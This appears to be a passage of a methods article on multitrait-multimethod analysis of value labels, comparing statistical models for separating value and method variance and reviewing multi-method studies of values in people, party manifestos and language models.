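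The constructed matrix shows why. Each column below reproduces the whole matrix equally well.

| | Unrelated formats | Weakly linked formats | More strongly linked formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between formats' method effects | 0 | .13 to .25 | .30 to .50 |
| Value share of ratings | .36 | .32 | .25 |
| Method share of ratings | .36 | .40 | .47 |
| Care with fairness | .50 | .44 | .29 |
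| Care with authority | .10 | 0 | −.29 |

If each format affects all the values equally, the matrix alone cannot show which of these columns is right. Whatever the formats share may be a link between their method effects or a general tendency for the values to occur together. Real formats will not be perfectly even, but the solution then depends on small differences that sampling error can easily hide. Information from outside the matrix helps. If the team trusts its editors' plan, in which care and authority are unrelated, the middle column is right and the value share of ratings is .32. The gap of .18 is the same in all three columns.

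The *correlated-uniqueness model* drops the format factors:

score for value *i* in format *j* = *a*ᵢⱼ × valueᵢ + remainderᵢⱼ

The model lets the remainders correlate within a format but not between formats. Like the hand calculation, it therefore assumes that different formats have unrelated method effects. It allows a format to have more than one kind of effect, so a rating scale could have a halo effect on care and fairness and a separate effect on authority. Marsh and Bailey obtained usable solutions from it for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones.

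A usable solution can still be wrong. In the constructed case with linked language-model scores, the correlated-uniqueness model would attribute the shared method variance to the values. This would raise the value weight for ratings from .60 to .69, giving a value share of .48. In Marsh and Bailey's simulations, the model overestimated value weights by only about .02 on average, but many of the simulated matrices had no links between methods.

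The *reference-method model* treats one format as the standard. Michael Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, proposed it with one method factor fewer than there are methods. If the rating scale is the reference, the equations are:

rating = *a* × care as rated + error
choice = *a* × care as rated + *b* × what is peculiar to choices + error

The value factor is uncorrelated by definition with the factors for the remaining methods, and the model has a unique solution. But "care" now means care as the rating scale measures it, including the halo effect. With ratings as the reference, about .25 of the variance in choices is shared with ratings (.42² / .72), and another third is specific to choices. With choices as the reference, .30 of the variance in ratings is shared with choices and .42 is specific to ratings. The model is useful if there is a good reason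 to prefer one format. Otherwise, the choice of reference only determines which format's specific variance is attributed to method.

All of these models add the value and method effects together. Campbell and O'Connell later suggested that methods might multiply correlations instead, so that a shared format would raise the correlation between closely related values more than the correlation between distant ones. In the constructed ratings, removing the value part leaves .36 for every pair of values, as addition predicts. Schmitt and Stults point to Michael Browne's direct product models for matrices that show the multiplicative pattern.

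### Testing the criteria without splitting the scores

Marsh and colleagues apply Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to correlations with measurement noise removed. Their students rated most of the motivations on three to five questions in each school subject. The researchers fitted one factor for each of the 25 combinations of construct and subject, then compared the correlations between the factors. This model rarely fails to converge because it has no method factors to estimate.

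The software tests each criterion as an average difference with its own standard error. The same construct in two subjects correlated at .43 on average. This was .28 higher than the average for different constructs in different subjects, but only .04 higher than the average for different constructs in the same subject. For mathematics, the second difference was zero. The standard errors of the overall averages were .005 or less because the study had 18,047 students. With 200 texts they would be roughly ten times larger, so a difference of .04 could not be distinguished from zero.

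The researchers treated constructs and school subjects as equally important. Self-concept in mathematics correlated at .51 with self-concept in physics and at .35 with wanting to do well in mathematics for its practical rewards. The difference of .16 is evidence for self-concept as a distinct trait, but also evidence against mathematics as a distinct area of motivation, because in this comparison anything that supports one necessarily weakens the other. Reading the table both ways makes sense when both dimensions matter. A team comparing tenants' and council staff's labels could do so, but it would be hard to argue that a seven-point scale is as important as fairness.

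In the constructed study, the four raters in the rating group could take the place of the questions. Each rater scores all three values, so the model should allow one rater's errors on the same letter to correlate across values. Marsh and colleagues made a similar allowance for questions with parallel wording, and advise researchers to choose such allowances before seeing the results. All four raters share the rating scale's method variance, so the factors would still contain it. Care and fairness would still correlate at about .75, as they did after the standard correction for reliability.

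### Crossed random effects for individual labels

A matrix uses one average score per text, which discards information about who gave each label. Analyzing the individual labels can keep that information. The logic of this analysis comes from an older calculation that needs only three averages from a matrix. Schmitt and Stults illustrate the older calculation with five raters' scores for employees on four qualities.

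| Average correlation | Employees | Constructed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait nor method shared | .29 | .11 |
| Method shared | .52 | .31 |
| Trait shared | .42 | .40 |

The first row estimates the general variance, which arises when, for example, some letters score high on everything. Subtracting it from the second row gives the method component, .23 for the employees and about .21 for the letters, and subtracting it from the third gives the trait component, .13 and .29. These figures are averages over all the methods, so they don't show that the rating scale's method share is much larger.

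A model with *crossed random effects* estimates the same components from the individual labels. The effects are crossed because each text meets several raters and each rater meets many texts. They are random because the model treats texts and raters as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. For the constructed study, the model is:

score = average + text + text × value + text × format + text × value × format + rater + noise

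| Component | What produces it | Constructed share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Letters that score high on every value in every format | .11 |
| Text × value | Letters that score high on one value in every format | .29 |
| Text × format | Letters that score high on every value in one format, such as through halo | .21 |
| Text × value × format | Letters that score high on one value in one format | 0 |
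| Noise in an average of four raters | Chance and individual readings | .39 |

The rater term captures how strict each rater is overall, which does not change the order of the texts when everyone in a group rates all of them. The text × value × format component is zero only because the constructed matrix has no effects of that kind, and it can be large in real data. When Marsh and colleagues split the variance of their noise-free factors in the same way, .33 of it was specific to one construct in one subject.

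A team can use the components to decide where to spend money. Suppose it has eight raters whose scores are of this average quality. If all eight use one format, the value share of the averaged label is .50. If four use one format and four use another with unrelated method effects, the share is .57, because averaging over formats reduces method variance as well as noise.

Chew and colleagues provide a framework of this kind for human labelling that separates item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies and passing conditions such as fatigue. It has no term for format, so the text × format component is an extension, although they mention task effects as future work. They applied the framework to the sentence-pair labels that annotators reviewed two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items varied much more than annotators (variances of .55 and .09).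 When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, annotators varied much more than items (1.41 and almost 0). A team therefore has to define what counts as a correct label before it can say where the errors come from.

For yes/no labels, the model estimates an underlying tendency and converts it into a probability. For example, the log-odds that a writer mentions care equal an average plus the effects of the text and the writer. Choices between two letters also fit, because a Bradley-Terry model calculates the log-odds of a choice by subtracting one letter's effects from the other's. Modeling the underlying tendency avoids the problem of yes/no correlations that fall only because one group is stricter. But the formats still have different units, and a simple version of the model assumes that the value has equal weight in each format on the log-odds scale. If that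 is implausible, the team needs a separate weight for each format, as in a factor model.

The variance shares for yes/no labels also depend on a convention, because a logistic model fixes the noise variance at about 3.29. Another of Chew and colleagues' models is of annotators' judgments of whether one another's labels were acceptable. With the fixed noise added to their estimates, about 21% of the variance comes from differences in the judges' strictness, 17% from the items, 4% from particular pairs of annotators, and less than 1% from differences between the people who gave the labels.

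Unequal numbers of labels per text are a minor problem. The analysis can include texts with two labels and texts with ten, and the model pulls its estimates for the texts with two closer to the average. Gaps in who labels what are a bigger problem. If each rater labels a separate batch, the model can't separate a rater's strictness from the weakness of the appeals in that batch. Chew and colleagues warn that having few annotators, few repeated judgments or little overlap can mix up the components, and that some estimated variances may be zero.

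Collecting many labels does not make up for having few raters. Chew and colleagues had 7,710 judgments but only four judges. A standard interval for a variance estimated from four people runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it, so their estimate of 1.16 for the variance between judges is compatible with values from about 0.4 to 16. Three formats are also too few to show how much formats in general vary. The team should describe the three it used and estimate the text × format component from the 200 texts.

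In *Analysing multitrait–multimethod data with structural equation models for ordinal variables*, Nussbeck, Eid and Lischetzke apply the reference-method factor model to ordered answers such as "weak", "moderate" and "strong", and use simulations to study the sample size it needs. In *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods*, Koch, Schultze and colleagues model interchangeable raters whose scores are not independent because the same people judge many targets. Labelling projects usually have raters of this kind. For an ordinary factor model of averages, Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 cases and at least three indicators per factor. They consider extra indicators often more useful than a fixed ratio of cases to unknowns.

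### How large method variance usually is

Organisational psychologists disagree about whether method variance is a serious problem. Podsakoff and colleagues' 2003 review relied heavily on Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley's analysis of 70 multitrait-multimethod studies. In that analysis, an average of 26.3% of the variance in a measure came from the method. The figure was 15.8% in marketing, 30.5% in education and 40.7% for measures of attitudes. The review also reported that one variable explained about 35% of the variance in another when the two measures shared a method, and about 11% when researchers controlled for the shared method.

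Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, list seven such analyses, in which the trait accounted for an average of 41% of the variance, the method for 24% and random error for 33%. Paul Spector, whom they name as a leading sceptic, asked in 2006 whether common method bias was an urban legend. He rejected the idea that a shared method automatically inflates correlations and argued that bias depends on the combination of construct and method. His *Method Variance* presents a "measure-centric" approach. Some of the evidence in the 2024 review fits his view. In a study of manufacturing plants, the method accounted for 4% of the variance in ratings of price and 25% in ratings of product quality, even though the same managers gave both.

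Lance and colleagues (2010) estimated that method accounts for 18% of the variance. They also found that the inflation from shared methods was almost completely offset by random error, which lowers correlations. If that is generally true, an observed correlation between two questionnaire scales may be close to the real one.

The constructed ratings show when the two effects cancel. Within that format, the observed correlation is .36 × the true correlation + .36. The bias is small for care and fairness, whose true correlation is .50 and observed correlation is .54, but large for care and authority, whose true correlation is .10 and observed correlation is .40. With shares close to those of Lance and colleagues (.40 for the trait and .18 for the method), the effects cancel at a true correlation of .30, but unrelated traits would still appear to correlate at .18. A team testing whether its labels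 separate distant values therefore cannot count on the effects cancelling.

The average also depends on the analysis, since all seven estimates come from factor models, which can fail to converge and can be hard to interpret. In *What Is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), a panel that included both Spector and Lance concluded that most remedies are of some use but none prevents faulty inferences. The estimates also mostly describe people's attitudes, jobs and performance, so a team needs to estimate the method's share for its own formats instead of assuming that 24% of the variance in its care labels comes from the method.

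### Which analysis suits which data

The choice depends mainly on whether the team has individual labels and whether its formats could share method variance.

| Data | Analysis | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix with three formats and separate raters | Hand calculation | Linked formats raise the value shares |
| A matrix whose formats may be linked | Gap between the same value and different values; outside information about one correlation between values | The gap is not a share |
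| At least four values and 250 texts, with unrelated formats | Correlated-uniqueness model | It counts any link between formats as value |
| About seven values, four formats and 1,000 texts | Correlated-methods model | No usable solution |
| One format that is a defensible standard | Reference-method model | "Value" means whatever the standard measures |
| Several raters per format and more than 200 texts | Tests of the criteria on noise-free correlations | Method variance stays in the factors |
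| Individual labels, especially yes/no labels or unequal numbers per text | Crossed random effects | Too few raters or too little overlap |

With only two formats, each value has one correlation, which can't be divided into two value weights. The team can report the correlation and the gap, or add a third format.

The team in the constructed example has individual labels from twelve raters, so it should start with a crossed random-effects model that lets the text × format component differ between formats. It can check the results against the hand calculation. If it later gives two of the formats to the same language model, it should keep human raters on the choice task, because without an independent format it could not detect the link between those two formats.

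## What multi-method studies of values have found

The constructed matrix contains every number that Campbell and Fiske's comparisons need. Published matrices for values often lack some of these numbers. Their correlations are computed across people, documents or language models, or across values or scenarios within one model. These studies don't directly test labels that people give to texts, but they show where different methods have agreed or disagreed about a value.

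### People's values on two questionnaires

Schwartz's ten values have done best. In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values* (2001), Schwartz, Melech and colleagues gave 200 Israeli students two questionnaires. The older Schwartz Value Survey asks people to rate the importance of abstract values such as "pleasure", while the newer portrait questionnaire uses short descriptions of people. Schwartz's chapter in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) prints the main part of what appears to be the same study's matrix of correlations, computed across students.

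| Value | Same value, other questionnaire | Closest different value, other questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | .70 | .49 (hedonism) |
| Security | .67 | .32 (conformity) |
| Self-direction | .63 | .38 (stimulation) |
| Power | .60 | .42 (achievement) |
| Benevolence | .55 | .20 (universalism) |
| Universalism | .55 | .25 (self-direction) |
| Achievement | .53 | .42 (power) |
| Hedonism | .50 | .49 (stimulation) |
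| Tradition | .50 | .27 (conformity) |
| Conformity | .44 | .32 (security) |

The same-value correlations average .57, and each is higher than all 18 correlations that share its row or column. The matrix therefore meets Campbell and Fiske's requirements that different methods agree and that same-value correlations exceed those between different values measured by different methods. Consistent with Schwartz's theory, each value's next-highest correlation is with a neighbour on his circle, and values on opposite sides correlate negatively. Power and universalism correlate at −.43 and −.26, depending on which questionnaire measured which, and self-direction and security at −.47 and −.32.

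Some values are only narrowly distinguished from each other. Across the two questionnaires, hedonism correlates at .50 with itself and at .49 with stimulation. Power and achievement correlate at .39 and .42. Dividing the average of those two figures by the typical same-value correlation for power and achievement (.56) gives an estimated correlation of about .72 between the values themselves, if the two questionnaires share no method variance. Power and achievement are one of three pairs whose overlap later led researchers to propose merging values, as Beierlein and colleagues describe. The other two pairs look more distinct in the Israeli matrix, where the same calculation gives about .50 for conformity and tradition and only .11 for universalism and benevolence. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, also found overlap between values in the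 40-item portrait questionnaire and proposed 15 narrower values.

One reason may be Schwartz's adjustment for people who call nearly every value important. He removed the effect of each student's average rating on each questionnaire from the correlations. After that, a student's ten scores on one questionnaire nearly cancel out, much as ipsative scores do, so the ten scores' correlations with any score on the other questionnaire add up to roughly zero. If one of those correlations is .57, the other nine must average about −.06, which is the actual average. A low average correlation between different values is therefore no evidence that the questionnaires separate them. The evidence is the pattern of positive and negative correlations, which the adjustment does not determine.

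*On the relative importance of personal values* points out that Schwartz's theory is about how people rank values against one another, but researchers validated it by collecting a separate rating for each value and then centring each person's ratings. Nobody had tested whether these centred ratings match what people say when they compare values directly.

The usual correction for reliability doesn't work on this matrix. With the internal consistencies that Schwartz reports, the corrected same-value correlations are 1.13 for tradition and 1.29 for self-direction, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Internal consistency measures how strongly the items for one value correlate with each other. Schwartz chose items to cover different parts of a value (for power, both wealth and authority), so internal consistency understates how repeatable the scores are. When Israeli students answered the portrait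 questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, the correlations between their two sets of scores were .66 to .88. If both questionnaires had a reliability of about .80, the corrected average same-value correlation would be about .71.

The study provides limited evidence about method effects, partly because the chapter leaves out the correlations between different values on the same questionnaire. Schwartz says the full matrix shows only a minor influence of method, but without those correlations readers can't check Campbell and Fiske's hardest comparison. The questionnaires are also fairly similar. Both use self-reports and rating scales, and Schwartz wrote some portraits by paraphrasing items from the older survey. For example, "protecting the environment" became a description of someone who thinks people should care for nature. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, the study is only a little closer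 to the validity end than a repeated questionnaire would be.

Schwartz also compared students in different fields. He expected economics students to value power more than humanities students do, and they scored 3.54 against 2.66 on the six-point portrait scale. He also expected the humanities students to score higher on universalism, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The samples were small, with 47 and 36 students. The main result has stronger support, since studies of 321 German students and of students in eastern Ukraine produced virtually the same matrix.

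The chapter also reports a correlation of .95 between the two questionnaires. Unlike the others, this correlation is calculated across the ten values, using the average importance that the whole sample gave to each. The two questionnaires could match this closely on the group's priorities and still give different results for every student.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a built-in multi-method design because it asks about each foundation in two ways. *Relevance* items ask how much a consideration, such as whether somebody suffered, matters in deciding what is right. *Judgment* items ask whether the person agrees with a moral statement. Across five samples with 464,229 people, factor models fitted better when they distinguished relevance items from judgment items. The type of question therefore affects people's answers, though an improvement in fit doesn't show by how much. *Moral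 Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) points to one likely cause. Judgment items clearly describe upholding a foundation, while relevance items sometimes describe upholding it and sometimes violating it. The same person also answers both kinds of item in one session of one questionnaire, so they are far from independent methods. In the YouGov experiments, changing from questionnaire items to vignettes made a larger difference, enough to move sanctity up the ranking.

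### Six measures of the moral foundations in party manifestos

The results for text are much worse. Stecker and Hopp used six automatic measures of the five moral foundations to score 810 party manifestos from 29 countries. The manifestos were originally in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, but the main comparison used the English version for every measure. Each measure scored every sentence separately for upholding and for violating each foundation. The researchers averaged the sentence scores for each manifesto and calculated correlations across manifestos.

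| Tool | How it scores a sentence | Correlations between different foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | Share of words on a list of 295 that experts chose | Close to 0 |
| Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 | Share of words on an extended list of 2,103 | Close to 0 |
| Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | Probabilities for 3,207 words, from news passages that crowdworkers highlighted | Mostly .3 to .5; negative between upholding and violating |
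| Distributed dictionary representation | Similarity of the sentence's average word vector to a few seed words | .6 to .9 |
| Contextual concept representation | Similarity of the whole sentence to questionnaire items and vignettes | .2 to .8 |
| MoralBERT | Ten classifiers trained on labelled social media posts | −.5 to .5 |

The figures are Kendall's tau, which is the share of manifesto pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau is usually lower than the ordinary correlation. In bell-shaped data, a tau of .33 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of .50.

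Stecker and Hopp concluded from the low agreement between the tools that almost no connection existed. The main exception was the two older dictionaries, the second of which contains the first one's vocabulary. Contextual concept representation also correlated slightly with MoralBERT and the extended dictionary. These figures are averages over all the foundations. If they include correlations between one tool's care scores and another tool's fairness scores, they understate the agreement on any single foundation. Even so, none of the results is close to the correlations of .44 to .70 that Schwartz found between his two questionnaires.

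This is a failure of convergent validity, and distributed dictionary representation also fails on discriminant validity. Its tau values of .6 to .9 between foundations correspond to ordinary correlations of about .81 to .99, so it ranks manifestos in nearly the same order whichever foundation it is supposed to measure. The seed words for all five foundations may sit close together in the space of word meanings, in which case the tool would measure how close a manifesto is to moral vocabulary in general. The correlations within this tool are much higher than its agreement with any other tool, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske associated with method variance.

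Low correlations between foundations are evidence of discriminant validity only if a tool's scores for each foundation also agree with another measure of that foundation. The two older dictionaries produce nearly uncorrelated foundation scores, but so would a tool that measured five unrelated things other than the foundations.

Chance errors probably can't explain the lack of agreement, because a manifesto has nearly 1,200 sentences on average and errors in single sentences should mostly cancel out. Stecker and Hopp also scored each manifesto in its original language with a translated version of each tool, and compared the result with the English score. The two scores correlated at around .6 for contextual concept representation, mostly at more than .6 for distributed dictionary representation, and at anywhere from 0 to more than .5 for the original dictionary. The first two tools therefore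 agree much better with their own translations than with each other, so checking either one only against its own translation would have made it look sound.

Stecker and Hopp then tested whether the choice of tool changes a conclusion. Political scientists have asked whether parties nearer the traditional, authoritarian and nationalist end of the cultural scale appeal to different foundations from parties at the green, alternative and libertarian end. Stecker and Hopp examined this with the 92 manifestos for which they had suitable expert ratings of the parties. More traditional parties used less language about fairness when it was measured with the dictionaries, but more when it was measured with contextual concept representation. The extended dictionary and distributed dictionary representation mostly showed no relationship. The dictionary results also differed between countries. For one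 of the two care scores, the translated dictionaries suggested a positive relationship with traditionalism in Dutch- and German-speaking countries, while the English dictionary suggested a negative one in English-speaking countries.

These regressions are weaker evidence than the correlations. Six tools with ten scores each make about 60 tests, so about three would reach the 5% level by chance alone. Stecker and Hopp also say they cannot vouch for the statistical robustness of the models. Chance may explain some of the scattered single findings, but it is unlikely to explain two tools having significant results in opposite directions for the same foundation.

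The tools may have agreed poorly on manifestos because their creators designed them for other kinds of text. They tested the original dictionary on sermons, the second version on short essays and the extended dictionary on news, and trained MoralBERT on social media posts. The word vectors in distributed dictionary representation came from Wikipedia. A manifesto is a long, formal document that covers a party's whole programme. If parties differ little in their overall appeal to care, the narrow range would also lower every correlation, as Campbell and Fiske warned. The tools might agree better on tweets or editorials, and Stecker and Hopp accept that their results may not carry over to other documents.

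The objection explains the failure well but is a weak defence of the tools, because researchers already use them on political texts and the study tested that use. If each tool captured some care content in manifestos, along with its own distortions, their care scores would correlate weakly but clearly. Researchers could test how much the type of text matters by running all six tools on sermons, news, tweets and manifestos and checking whether agreement rises when the text resembles the kind a tool was designed for.

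The study cannot show which tool is right, if any, because nobody had labelled the manifestos for the five foundations. The closest thing to an outside standard was "Traditional Morality", a category that human coders had already applied to the manifestos. Contextual concept representation matched it best by far. This is evidence that the tool detects traditional moral language, but not that it can tell sanctity from authority. Stecker and Hopp also excluded generative language models, partly because of their cost and unpredictable output, so the study did not test how well labels from such models agree with the six tools or with one another.

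The experiments by Kern and colleagues and by Reiter and colleagues covered only hate speech and offensive language, in variants of one task, so they can't show whether people's labels for care, fairness and authority would agree across ratings, paired choices and free text. Collecting human labels for these values in several formats would test this.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour across 25 models

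Contreras includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models, though its traits are behavioural tendencies, not moral values. The matrix correlates 25 models' scores on the five tendencies from the new questionnaire with their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits. The largest of the 25 correlations was .53, between boldness and extraversion. With 25 models, it would have had to reach about .59 to be significant after correction for the number of tests, so none of the correlations was significant. The matrix has no validity diagonal because the two questionnaires measure different traits, and both use the same five-point agreement scale. The results suggest that the five tendencies are not simply the Big Five under new names, which is a fairly limited conclusion.

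Comparing the models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their writing is a better test. Agreement between the two is low on average but varies somewhat among the five tendencies.

| Tendency | Self-description with human ratings | Self-description with judge models' ratings | Human ratings with judge models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
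| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People can evidently detect differences between models that the models' self-descriptions mostly don't reflect. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description put it slightly below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-description put it two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above. Noise in the human ratings doesn't fully explain these gaps, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78 with the self-descriptions.

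The self-descriptions also do badly on Campbell and Fiske's hardest comparison. Within the questionnaire, responsiveness correlated at −.63 with boldness, and deference at −.64 with guardedness. Both correlations are stronger than any between a self-description and an outside rating of the same tendency.

On responsiveness, the self-descriptions agreed with the judge models at .53 but with people at only .18. A researcher who had used only the judge models as the second method would have found good convergent validity. The judges and the models they rated are all language models, so the extra agreement could come from shared method variance, perhaps a common idea of what a helpful assistant is like. Controlling for the length and formatting of the responses did not remove the extra agreement. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (*p* = .04) in a single uncorrected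 test. Contreras estimates that confirming even the .40 agreement for verbosity would take about 50 models. The 25 models came from only 17 developers, and models from the same developer are not independent cases.

A study that *GYROval* summarises suggests why questionnaires can work for people and fail for models. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared the answers with large human samples. Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, so that a person who agrees with "I like meeting people" should disagree with "I avoid company". Raw scores on regular and reverse-worded items correlated at −.69 to −.82 in the human samples. In the models they correlated at +.61 to +.81, meaning that models that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with its opposite too. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance in the models' answers, against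 9–16% in people's. This problem would be hard to see in a questionnaire with few reverse-worded items, and the models' tendency to agree would make their scores look highly reliable.

### Stated values and choices

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the values that models endorse with the actions they favour. They gave open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's attitudes. They scored the answers by the probability of each answer letter, by the likelihood of the full answer, and by sampling free responses. They then had the models rate actions in everyday scenarios where each value was relevant, such as whether somebody should take elderly in-laws into their home. For each model, they calculated the correlation between value and action scores across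 value-action pairs. Most correlations were between .1 and .3 under all three scoring methods, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios, so some actions may poorly express the values they were meant to represent, which would lower the correlations. The three scoring methods are also just different ways of interpreting one model's answers to one set of questions. All three were sensitive to changes in the prompt and in the order or labels of the options, though results were steadier for larger models.

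*Mind the Gap* shows how much a comparison of models' stated and revealed preferences depends on the answer options. It covers 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. To measure stated preferences, the researchers ask each model which of two values matters more. To measure revealed preferences, they have it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict. They then correlate the two resulting rankings of the 16 values separately for each model.

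When models had to choose a side in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely from model to model. Most correlations rose when the stated questions allowed neutral answers, which the researchers left out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about .2 to about .7. Forced answers to near-ties add noise to a ranking, so removing them should raise the correlations. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many correlations fell to zero or below, because models took a side so rarely that little was left to rank.

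With 16 values, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard error of about .26, so Llama's .2 could easily be chance, but its .7 almost certainly isn't. The correlation also needs a baseline. If most models put truthfulness near the top and creativity near the bottom, a model's stated ranking will correlate with other models' choices as well as its own. Comparing one model's stated ranking with another's revealed ranking would give the equivalent of Campbell and Fiske's baseline, but the three protocols compare each model only with itself.

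The answer options also affected whether more capable models had stated and revealed preferences that agreed better. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, capability and agreement correlated at .58 when the stated questions allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas did not. Under the other two protocols, the correlations were −.20 and −.04.

### Lives in different countries

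*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the clearest example of a finding that depends on one answer option. Using a method that forced the model to choose between two outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues presented every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, three times each, and asked GPT-4o how strongly it preferred one over the other. They used two versions of the scale, one with four points and no neutral answer, and one with five points and "No preference" in the middle.

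On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. The correlation between the two formats can't be calculated because the five-point scores have no variance.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of forced choice. Their result rules out a strong preference that GPT-4o would volunteer in any format, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no preference. Training may teach a model to say that all lives are equal even if it would act otherwise, and the hierarchy reappeared when the neutral answer was removed. Deciding between these explanations would take a third method, such as tasks in which the model allocates aid without being asked about the worth of lives. The test also covered only one model,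 so it can't show how common the effect is.

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues varied the format of questions about six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, with five models. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite ends of each dimension, and the researchers then asked the models which version they preferred. For three dimensions, the average preference differed significantly depending on whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed the results for three dimensions, but not the same three. Preferences about power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, changed significantly only with the number of points on the scale. These results support Spector's view that method effects depend on the particular combination of construct and method, but they concern average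 scores, not correlations.

### Rankings of models that hold

Some results hold when researchers change how they ask. *GYROval* gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options and counted how often each model chose the secular option over the sacred one, or the emancipative option over the obedient one. The scenarios cover seven themes, from family to work, and four roles, in which the model advises somebody, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges what somebody else did. Eleven models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

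The researchers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Random rankings give an average W of .50 when there are two of them and .25 when there are four, so a raw W means little unless it is compared with the chance level. Agreement was higher than chance for all four kinds of change (role, theme, language and temperature), on each of the two scales and on both combined. Average scores still changed a great deal. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when they judged somebody else's behaviour, but only 57% when they acted for a user.

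The ranking is most stable at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while T-lite, a smaller model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale depending on its role. Users of the benchmark can probably trust that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chooses emancipative options more often than most other models, but not that the eighth-ranked model does so more often than the twelfth.

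The design explains part of this success. Every scenario offers two printed options, so changing the role or theme changes the content but not the format. The option that counted towards a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, and they kept the order fixed in the main run. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language, and its rank would look stable for a reason unrelated to values. The researchers acknowledge this risk and plan to rerun some models with the options reversed. A pilot test found no substantial order effects, but they could not recover its details. Two of the 20 models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers throughout, so the panel has at most 19 independent members.

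Agreement is harder to find when the response format really changes. *GYROval* cites another benchmark that compared models' answers to the 40-item portrait questionnaire with their free-text responses to concrete situations. The median correlation within a model was .04. Among Israeli students, the same questionnaire agreed with the older survey at .57. These are quite different comparisons, since the student figure compares two rating scales across people and the model figure compares a rating scale with free text within each model. Still, evidence that the questionnaire measures people's values apparently does not transfer to models.
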